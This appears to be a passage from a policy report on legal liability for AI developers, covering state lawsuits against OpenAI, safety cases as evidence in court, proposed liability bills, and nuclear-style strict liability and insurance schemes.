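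At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida was the first, on 1 June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also wants the court to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. The suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, so the case could test several routes to liability.

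### How safety rules and safety cases become evidence

A breach of a safety rule often helps a claimant prove negligence, even if only a regulator can enforce the rule. In many American states, breaking a statute counts as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In Britain, victims can't sue for a breach of the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act, but they can use a company's conviction as evidence in a negligence case.

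Complying with regulations usually helps a company's defense, but the company can still be liable because a rule may set only a minimum standard. American medical devices are a partial exception. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the safety of devices with full premarket approval. In 1996 it had refused to extend that protection to devices cleared through the 510(k) process, which tests equivalence to a device already on the market more than safety. A triage tool cleared through 510(k) would therefore not be protected.

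Some legislators want to make compliance a stronger defence. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore avoid liability if it had published both documents, even if its protocol was weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a Californian think tank, instead treats liability without a blanket exemption as the "backstop" for a developer's other duties. A narrower compromise would protect a company only if an independent assessor had checked its evidence and the company had then kept its promises.

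A safety case can help either side in a lawsuit. The triage provider's safety case would record why it added the rule that catches dangerous vital signs. If the hospital had switched that rule off, this record would be the provider's strongest evidence. But if the man's vital signs had been normal, his family's lawyer would point to the page that lists such cases as a risk the provider had accepted. The provider would then have to show that it warned the hospital and that no reasonable safeguard was available.

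Companies may respond by writing less down. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that people acting as jurors tended to punish companies more if they had done a risk analysis, even a sound one. To avoid discouraging repairs, American courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, but most don't give similar protection to a company's own safety analysis. This is a good reason to make safety cases compulsory, because companies could then not gain an advantage in court by staying ignorant of their risks.

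### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

Nuclear law offers the best-known model. In most countries with reactors, the operator pays for an accident whether or not anyone was careless, must hold insurance, and is the only company that victims need to sue. The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of each large reactor buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million for each one they run. With 95 reactors, the total is

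$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion.

As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap limits what the industry pays and does nothing to limit the damage.

Under a similar law for AI, victims would not have to explain how a model failed. Insurers would have a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more, and a shared fund would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety. Developers would also pay for accidents that reasonable care does not prevent, so they might postpone experiments that are dangerous even when well run.

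The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to people who never bought the product or agreed to its terms. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for such people to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, goes further in a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and stop them from passing the cost to customers by contract. Victims would have six years from discovering the injury to sue, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

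One objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers may refuse to cover such risks. They have little history to base prices on, and one faulty update could injure patients in a thousand hospitals on the same day. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A legislature could start by requiring a modest amount of cover and raise it as insurers gain experience.

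Courts also can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million a year. An owner who cared only about money would spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the risk justifies. Compulsory insurance of $500 billion would narrow the gap, but insurers are unlikely to provide that much.

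Insurance can fall far short of the harm caused by an accident. Japanese law required TEPCO to hold ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima nuclear plant, but compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but it could not have paid on its own. The state advanced most of the money, which TEPCO and other power companies are repaying over decades.

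Strict liability could also discourage useful products. A developer of medical AI would have to compensate the patients its product harms but would receive only part of the value of the lives it saves, so it might abandon a product that does far more good than harm. Something similar happened in the United States in the 1980s, when lawsuits helped drive childhood vaccine manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault, financed by a small tax on each dose. A levy on AI services could finance a similar fund for injured patients. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same, so it would do little to make medical AI safer unless the rate rose with each provider's record of harm.
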